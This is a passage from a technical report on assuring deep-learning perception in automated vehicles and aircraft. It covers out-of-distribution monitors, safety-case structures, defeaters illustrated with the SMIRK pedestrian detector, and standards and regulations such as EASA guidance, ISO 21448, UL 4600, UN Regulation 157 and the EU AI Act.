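The product is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00006. In a million encounters, 1,000 involve OOD objects, the monitor accepts 200 of these, and the network errs on 60 of the 200. If *O* means that the object is OOD, *A* that the monitor accepts it and *E* that the network errs, the general rule is

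P(*O* and *A* and *E*) = P(*O*) × P(*A* | *O*) × P(*E* | *O* and *A*).

The last two factors are conditional probabilities, so replacing them with overall rates gives the wrong result. For example, if the network errs in 1% of all encounters, using 0.01 as the third factor gives 2 undetected errors in a million encounters instead of 60.

A subtler mistake is to use the network's error rate on all OOD objects. Suppose this rate is also 30%, so that the network errs on 300 of the 1,000. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 objects that the monitor accepts could be among those 300, so the true result could be anything from 0 to 0.0002. The higher part of this range is more likely if the monitor uses the network's own features, because a dog with cat-like features then causes errors in both.

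The unit also matters. If 0.00006 were a rate per image and the camera took ten images a second, the car would average one undetected error every 28 minutes.

The branch also needs a goal about what happens after an alarm. Suppose the car responds unsafely to 5% of the alarms that OOD objects set off. This adds 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.00004, which raises the total to 0.0001. This term would be far larger for an unfamiliar pedestrian in SMIRK, because an alarm there cancels the braking.

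A bigger problem is that all three numbers describe the OOD objects that the car will meet, which nobody has sampled. Reviewers can count strange objects in a random selection of recordings, but not those that will appear next year. The other two numbers come from objects that developers chose. If a maker used SMIRK's shapes as evidence, it would put the monitor's miss rate at zero, and the whole branch would come to zero. An oval beside the strategy should therefore state the assumption that the test objects represent those on the road.

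The maker could instead support the figure of 0.00006 directly, without dividing the claim. This would take about 50,000 randomly chosen encounters without an undetected error, at 95% confidence, and would work whether or not the failures of the network and the monitor are related. Dividing the claim takes less effort because developers can test on OOD objects without waiting to encounter them, but the argument then depends on the assumption in the oval.

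### Arguments organised by known weaknesses

AMLAS follows the order of development, so evidence about one weakness can be split across several branches of the argument, each of which can look acceptable on its own. The training data without a construction worker belong to stage 3, the test results to stage 5, and the decision to cancel braking to stage 6.

Engineers at Bosch have proposed organising the argument by "safety concerns", the reasons a network may perform poorly. Abrecht and colleagues sort 14 of them into four categories: the open world, the data, the characteristics of deep networks, and the way developers analyse and evaluate them. The first and last categories apply to any component of an automated car, and the other two are specific to deep learning. In this structure, a single goal about people absent from the training data could bring together everything relevant to the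 construction worker.

Abrecht and colleagues trace each concern to its possible effect on the road. For instance, a network that was never trained on a certain stop sign may misread it, and the car may fail to stop. A network can also miss a familiar stop sign because someone has attached a pattern designed to cause an error. The wrong output is the same in both cases, but training on more images of signs would help only in the first. Abrecht and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to deal with wrong outputs without asking what caused them.

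They also think concerns carry over from one project to another more easily than remedies do. Car makers in Germany and Japan both have to deal with rare objects, but the right remedy for each depends on its sensors and on what the car does with the output.

Rare objects are especially difficult to handle because there may be so many kinds of them. If 1,000 kinds of object each appear in one encounter in a million, together they account for the 1 in 1,000 encounters in the worked example. Collecting images of 100 of these kinds would cover only a tenth of those encounters. Ordinary training doesn't help either, since it usually gives every image the same weight, however severe the consequences of an error.

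Willers and colleagues published the first version of the list in 2020, with nine concerns. By 2024 it had 14, partly because the engineers split some of the old ones. After changing this much, the list may well change again, so a safety case that answers every item can still miss a weakness. Borg and colleagues report that Willers and colleagues also left open how a maker can tell when it has covered a concern sufficiently. The word "sufficient" in AMLAS raises the same problem.

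### Confidence that changes with the conditions

Both structures produce an argument that stays the same while the car drives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance want the car to recalculate how well the argument holds in its current surroundings. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to combine evidence about the data, the detector's robustness and the tests with conditions such as fog and light, which come from their hazard analysis of a self-parking car. Sensor readings update the probabilities during the drive, and the network produces an estimate of safety and a measure of its uncertainty.

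For example, a detector might work in 99% of cases in clear air and 90% in fog. If the sensors indicate a 70% chance of fog, confidence in the detector is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 93%. The car could slow down whenever this figure falls below a limit.

The calculation responds only to conditions its designers included. If an electric scooter appeared in clear daylight, the confidence would stay at 99%, even if the detector's training data contained no electric scooters. The method is therefore better suited to covariate shift, such as a change in the weather, than to new kinds of object.

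Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits of the ODD by learning rules from simulated drives, and some of the published rules look wrong. Under one pair of rules, a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside the ODD only if the value for fog is below about 2,600. Elsewhere in the study, this value is the visibility in metres. If it means the same here, the rules allow the car to drive fast in heavy rain only when visibility is poor. They probably reflect chance patterns in the simulations. An engineer can read the rules and notice the problem, which would be much harder if a neural network had set the limits.

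### Relying on a simpler safeguard

Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering relies on assumptions that no longer hold for systems that learn and act on their own in open environments. It assumes that a human can take over, that the system behaves predictably, that its operating conditions are well defined, and that its specification is complete before use. One response is to add a safeguard that meets more of these assumptions, so that the safety case depends less on the network.

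Suppose a network plans the car's speed, and a short conventional program brakes whenever the distance to the nearest object ahead falls below

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Engineers can prove that a car obeying this rule stops before a stationary object, whatever the network does. Rueß and Burton express the general goal as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*. If emergency braking (EB) starts in one of the states that the engineers know to be safe, *S*, the car must remain in *S*.

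The safeguard doesn't need to recognise the object, so it works equally well for a pedestrian, a scooter and an overturned lorry. AMLAS allows for such designs by letting developers give the network less demanding safety requirements if a component without machine learning provides redundancy.

However, the proof covers only the rule, which depends on a correct distance. If the radar misses the object, the program won't brake. A rule this simple will also cause ghost braking, which SMIRK uses a network to reduce. Its radar, which is not a learned component, detects an object, and the network then determines whether to brake for it. As a result, every correct stop depends on the network.

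Engineers could instead make the car brake unless the network identifies the object as harmless. The car would then usually brake for an unfamiliar pedestrian, though the network could still mistake them for something harmless. The car would also brake for unfamiliar litter, so the design works best at low speeds, for instance in a car park or a warehouse, where a needless stop does little harm.

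Volvo's emergency brake was off in the Tempe accident, so it could not help. A safety case that relies on a safeguard must therefore include evidence that the safeguard stays on and that its commands take priority.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. People who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

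SMIRK gives her argument some support. One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. But the test allows two or more misses in up to 3% of sequences. With the monitor on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK passes the test but fails the requirement as written.

One of the two limits is presumably a slip, and Borg and colleagues published everything a reader needs to find it. It remained even though reviewers from all the participating organisations had formally inspected the requirements, first separately and then together. Borg and colleagues used the overlap between the separate inspections to estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version of this technique, if one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the document probably contains about 20 × 15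 / 10 = 30 faults. Together the two reviewers have found 25, so about five are left. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everybody to notice, as they may be when all the reviewers hope that the system will pass.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to counter this bias with Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of safety case. The people writing the case must look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They record each defeater in the argument, then refute it, change the system or the claim, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. Reviewers can see which objections the writers considered and how they responded.

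For SMIRK, the record might include these entries:

| Defeater | What the published evidence says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The average miss rate hides one type of pedestrian | About 9% for the construction worker within 50 m | The defeater stands, so the system or the claim must change |
| The monitor rejects real pedestrians | It causes 2,762 extra misses in the verification images | The defeater stands, unless the driver reliably brakes |
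| Two misses in a row of five images are too common | 2.3%, against a limit of 1% or 3% | Depends on which limit is correct |
| Real obstacles don't look like cubes and pyramids | No evidence, since the simulated road has no other obstacles | A remaining doubt, which matters if SMIRK leaves the simulator |

Checking the first three entries takes only arithmetic on published results, so recording defeaters would probably have exposed these problems before publication. The last entry, "the car may meet an object unlike any in our tests", applies to every safety case for an open road, and engineers can't refute it by running more tests on objects they have thought of. At best they can limit the damage with a safeguard that doesn't need to recognise the object, or collect evidence that such encounters are rare.

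Assurance 2.0 also can't ensure that a team searches hard for flaws in its own argument. A team that wants approval could fill its record with weak defeaters and refute them all. The method is likely to work better if someone else supplies the defeaters, such as a separate team assigned to find faults.

### Safety cases that outsiders can't check

Outsiders can supply defeaters only if they can see the evidence. SMIRK's code, its 185 gigabytes of images and its test reports are public. Even so, Borg and colleagues found companies highly reluctant to put their names on anything that might imply liability, and had to remove most of the information about which partner had contributed what before the project could go ahead.

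Companies that sell automated vehicles disclose much less. In 2025 the American company Aurora began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston, after announcing that it had completed its safety case. It has published the framework of the safety case, which draws partly on UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles. The top-level claims are that the lorry is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

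A reader of this framework can check whether Aurora has considered a subject, such as what the lorry does when a sensor fails. Finding a problem like SMIRK's construction worker would require the test results for each type of pedestrian, which are not public. Companies may withhold such results to protect trade secrets or reduce the risk of lawsuits, among other reasons. As a result, only the company and any auditor or regulator it gives access to can judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

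## What standards and regulators ask for

Most standards and regulations for deep-learning components don't specify how much evidence is enough, so a regulator who has a company's test results must still decide whether they are sufficient. Many of these documents are drafts or voluntary standards. The binding ones mostly set goals, such as data that represent the operating conditions well enough, and the applicant proposes the measures and the values to be met.

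### EASA's three texts

EASA, which approves aircraft designs in the European Union, classifies AI systems by the role people play. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

| Text | Date | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
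| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General rules for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal, with comments closed |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft, with comments closed |

In the foreword to Issue 2, EASA offers a first set of usable objectives but not "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA may still refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document about a particular approval project, so the paper can matter a great deal to an individual applicant. According to its AI roadmap, EASA already applies its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product whose features the existing rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, uses EASA's four building blocks: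 trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation.

The NPA is the first step towards general rules. The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. This phase of the agency's work will end in 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

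### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned activities showing that errors in data and training have been found and corrected. It replaces tracing requirements to code, which does not work for neural networks. Following the W-shaped process in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), developers of a runway detector would define the operating conditions, derive requirements for the data, and collect and label images. They would keep the training and test images independent, train the network and verify it. They would then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because they may have rounded the weights to save memory, which slightly changes the network they tested.

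EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. The system's domain might be "daylight landings at ten named airports". If the learned component is a camera-based detector, its ODD must translate this into conditions that affect a camera, such as sun height, viewing angle and the state of the runway markings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this translation as a key remaining difficulty and finds EASA's guidance on it limited. Developers judge the data against the ODD, so later checks can miss mistakes in the ODD itself. For example, if nobody lists cargo on the runway, no data requirement will mention it, and a dataset with no images of it can pass every later check.

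Issue 2 also asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs. The simplest bound uses a test set. If *n* independent test images come from the distribution that the detector will meet in use, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 2% supports a claim that the true error rate is at most 3.2%. Reducing the term to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. When the detector makes no errors, the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests gives a much tighter bound. Neither formula applies to inputs from a different distribution than the test images.

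Two properties of the data help determine whether the bound is meaningful. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as in operation. Improving one can worsen the other. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of landings, and the detector errs on 10% of those images and 1% of the rest. Its error rate in operation is then about 1.1%. To cover low sun thoroughly, developers might make it 20% of the test set, which would raise the measured error rate to 2.8%. They can correct for this by weighting the images if they know how common low sun is in operation.

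EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for concrete ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. EASA says that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years studying generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls these topics central to making assurance practicable, but it sets no measure or threshold that applies to every applicant. A common measure or threshold for completeness would be hard to set, since any score depends on the list of conditions that the developers drew up.

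### Unfamiliar inputs and explanations in aviation

Issue 2 includes objectives for monitoring in operation. The applicant should design the system to check that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and that outputs stay within their performance limits. Range and distribution need different monitors, because a range check can reject a single image that is too dark, while a change in distribution usually shows only over many images. For example, if 12 of the last 200 landings had a low sun and only two were expected from the training data, the chance of this happening at random is about one in a million, assuming the landings are independent. Each of those 12 images could still be ordinary on its own. Neither check is likely to detect an unfamiliar object in an image with ordinary brightness and contrast, so an applicant who fully meets the objective may still need another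 safeguard.

The paper separates explanations for developers, authorities and investigators, which it places under AI assurance, from explanations for people using the system in flight or in a control tower, which it places under human factors. For both, the applicant works out who needs what information and proposes a method. EASA asks only that the level of explanation be "fit for the safety and operational context". This flexibility is sensible, since a pilot and an investigator need different things, but it also allows saliency maps that would fail the random-weights test, so an authority would have to ask for evidence about the explanation method itself.

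EASA's fourth building block, safety risk mitigation, provides for cases where explanations are not enough. The UK special condition refers to managing the residual risk in the "AI black box". In practice, this suggests measures such as an independent monitor or a conventional backup.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing. Read literally, this would exclude any deep network that interprets camera images. EASA's framework is less strict and would allow such a network if the applicant can bound its errors and contain those that remain.

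In the same article, EASA lists the problems the NPA addresses, including how a system behaves on data from outside its intended domain. The proposal would require training, validation and test data that accurately represent the operating conditions. It would also limit how critical a function AI may perform at first, and forbid learning during operation. A maker could still retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

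Proposed Issue 3 makes all of these objectives more important because it covers operations in which the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). When no user is present, nobody can read an explanation, and an alarm about an unfamiliar input has to trigger an automatic response that is safe without human help. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system, or any Level 3 system that a person can override, before 2035.

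### The unfinished industry standard

Aviation authorities rarely write detailed engineering methods themselves and tend to recognise an industry standard instead, as they did with DO-178C for software. EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an American standards body, are writing the counterpart for machine learning through a joint committee formed in 2019. The standard is ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983.

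The standard has not been published. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed ED-324 among the standards still under development. The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The standard will be voluntary, but EASA has named the committee's work as one of the sources it will use to complete its own means of compliance.

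The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before use. It excludes functions above level C, the level for failures that would noticeably reduce safety margins or burden the crew but would be unlikely to kill anyone. For failures of this severity, the usual target for large aircraft is fewer than one in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners might accumulate in a year. Catastrophic failures would require three billion hours, so the level C limit restricts the first learned components to functions whose failure rates could conceivably be tested directly.

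The limit on criticality in the first issue of ED-324 also excludes some cases with unusually good evidence, such as a network with a few sensor inputs and strong formal proofs of the kind that ForMuLA examined.

The committee's material says that a deployed model is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also says that safety in machine learning means performance at thresholds, with some errors accepted. These statements appear to conflict, because a detector that misses one runway in 1,000 is not correct in the way that a sorting program is. They are compatible only if "correct" means that the network's error rate is within the accepted threshold, in which case qualification depends on how the developers measured that rate.

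### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, deals with malfunctions. A network that mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge hasn't malfunctioned, since the computer carried out its calculation exactly as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of failure under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard is voluntary, and it sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

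| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stop sign in clear daylight | A stop sign with low sun behind it |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | An odd vehicle that the car drives into |

Engineers first look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and change the design or restrict the operational design domain (ODD) until the known hazards are acceptable. They then search for unknown hazards, such as by driving long distances or simulating random combinations of conditions, and can then address the ones they find. Finally, they argue that the hazards still undiscovered pose a small enough risk. The manufacturer decides what counts as small enough and justifies the choice.

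There is a way to estimate how much remains undiscovered. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose reviewers examine 50,000 randomly chosen encounters and find 25 kinds of object that appear only once. The chance that the next encounter involves a kind they have never seen is then about 1 in 2,000. ISO 21448 doesn't require this estimate, but in a safety argument it would be better than guessing the share of unfamiliar objects. The estimate assumes that the mix of objects stays the same, so it couldn't have predicted the arrival of electric scooters. It also doesn't show whether the network will handle a new object safely.

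ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both car standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional standard, and is also voluntary. Its main additions concern data. Engineers set safety requirements for the dataset, analyse how flaws in it could lead to hazards, and manage it throughout its life as they would a physical part. They also derive requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's requirements and build an assurance argument, much as in AMLAS. The maker still decides how much data to collect, what error rate to accept and whether an explanation method is useful.

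### UL 4600 and the UN regulations

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out how to judge a safety case. It lists many subjects for the case to consider, with different degrees of obligation. An assessor independent of the developers checks that the case addresses them, that the argument is coherent and that evidence supports it. No list can be complete, but working through one makes it harder to overlook hazards such as people lying in the road. UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the vehicle. Companies choose whether to use it, and no US federal rule requires them to do so before putting an automated car on the road.

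Its most useful tool for unfamiliar inputs may be the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. Suppose the case includes the claim that a monitor flags 80% of unfamiliar objects. Reviewers later find 50 such objects in recordings from the road, and the monitor flagged only 30 of them. If the claim were true, a result this bad would have about 1 chance in 1,000, so the maker has to revise the argument. The reviewers must find the objects without relying on the monitor, or they will overlook the ones it missed.

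UN vehicle regulations do bind, in countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It contains unusually concrete requirements. When another vehicle cuts in, under stated conditions, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs *v*²/12 metres to remove this difference and covers another 0.35*v* metres, relative to the other vehicle, before the brakes take hold. Dividing the total by *v* gives the formula. For a car travelling 10 metres per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

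An inspector can test this without knowing whether the car contains a neural network. But the formula doesn't show that the car will recognise an unusual vehicle when it cuts in. For other scenarios, Regulation 157 imposes a more general duty not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and requires an audit of the maker's safety management. It doesn't require an explanation of the network's outputs.

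In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which its parent forum was due to vote on in June. The draft combines an audit of the maker's organisation, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. A companion text covers countries like the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

### Planned changes to medical devices

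The maker of a medical device may want to retrain it for new kinds of patient or scanner. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, so that the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but the maker can use an approved plan only for changes that follow the plan.

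For example, the maker of a tumour-detection network might expect hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The plan could allow retraining on images from that scanner if the new network detects at least 90% of tumours there and does no worse on the old scanners. Detecting 29 out of 29 tumours would support the 90% figure at 95% confidence. The test on the old scanners is just as important, because retraining may have made the network worse on them.

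A plan like this is suited to a foreseen covariate shift. It provides no protection until the device is retrained, so the maker also needs a way to detect when images from the new scanner start to arrive. The plan is less useful for unforeseen changes. If a new disease appears in the scans, the plan will probably contain no suitable test, and teaching the device to diagnose the disease would usually change its intended use and require a new application.

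### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must supply instructions that state the expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and any means the system has of explaining its output. The article doesn't require a saliency map or an account of the network's inner workings.

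Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings, and makers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. A maker could list foreseeable conditions such as fog and glare in the instructions under Article 13, but only the general duty of resilience applies to an object nobody foresaw, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it.

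These duties were to start in August 2026 for some high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For aircraft and cars, the Act works by amending each sector's own laws, so Articles 13 and 15 do not take direct effect on either date. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 amend those for vehicles, to require the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. In aviation, EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. Car makers will meet them through future type-approval rules. Until such rules exist, the Act adds little that an engineer could test a pedestrian detector against.

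### Judging the process, the performance or the argument

The texts differ in what an authority must judge. EASA's learning assurance and ED-324 focus on the development process. Regulation 157's formula tests the car's behaviour. UL 4600 has an assessor examine the safety argument. Most of them borrow from each other, but the difference in emphasis matters, as the example of SMIRK's construction worker shows.

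A process review could have found the problem before any test, but only if someone had thought to list types of clothing in the data requirements. A reviewer would then have noticed that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. More fundamentally, a good process is only indirect evidence of a good network. Learning assurance doesn't yet have a safety record like that of DO-178C, and two networks from the same process can behave differently in new conditions.

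Performance tests avoid this objection because they measure the actual network without requiring anyone to understand it. They still did not reveal SMIRK's problem, mainly because the requirement was an average over all pedestrians. A regulator could set a limit for each group, but only for groups it can name. A maker who knows the tests in advance can also train the network to pass them.

An assessor of the argument could have asked why an alarm cancels the braking. Someone reviewing the data or testing performance would not necessarily have asked this. Assessing the argument is the only approach that covers the network, the monitor and the response to an alarm together. It also depends most on the assessor's skill and independence, and two assessors may disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

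Whichever approach an authority takes, any claim about unforeseen objects assumes that they resemble the test objects. An authority can require the maker to document this assumption and measure how well it holds after release, but it must decide without those measurements whether to let the first vehicles operate. EASA suggests that authorities work out early which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment.
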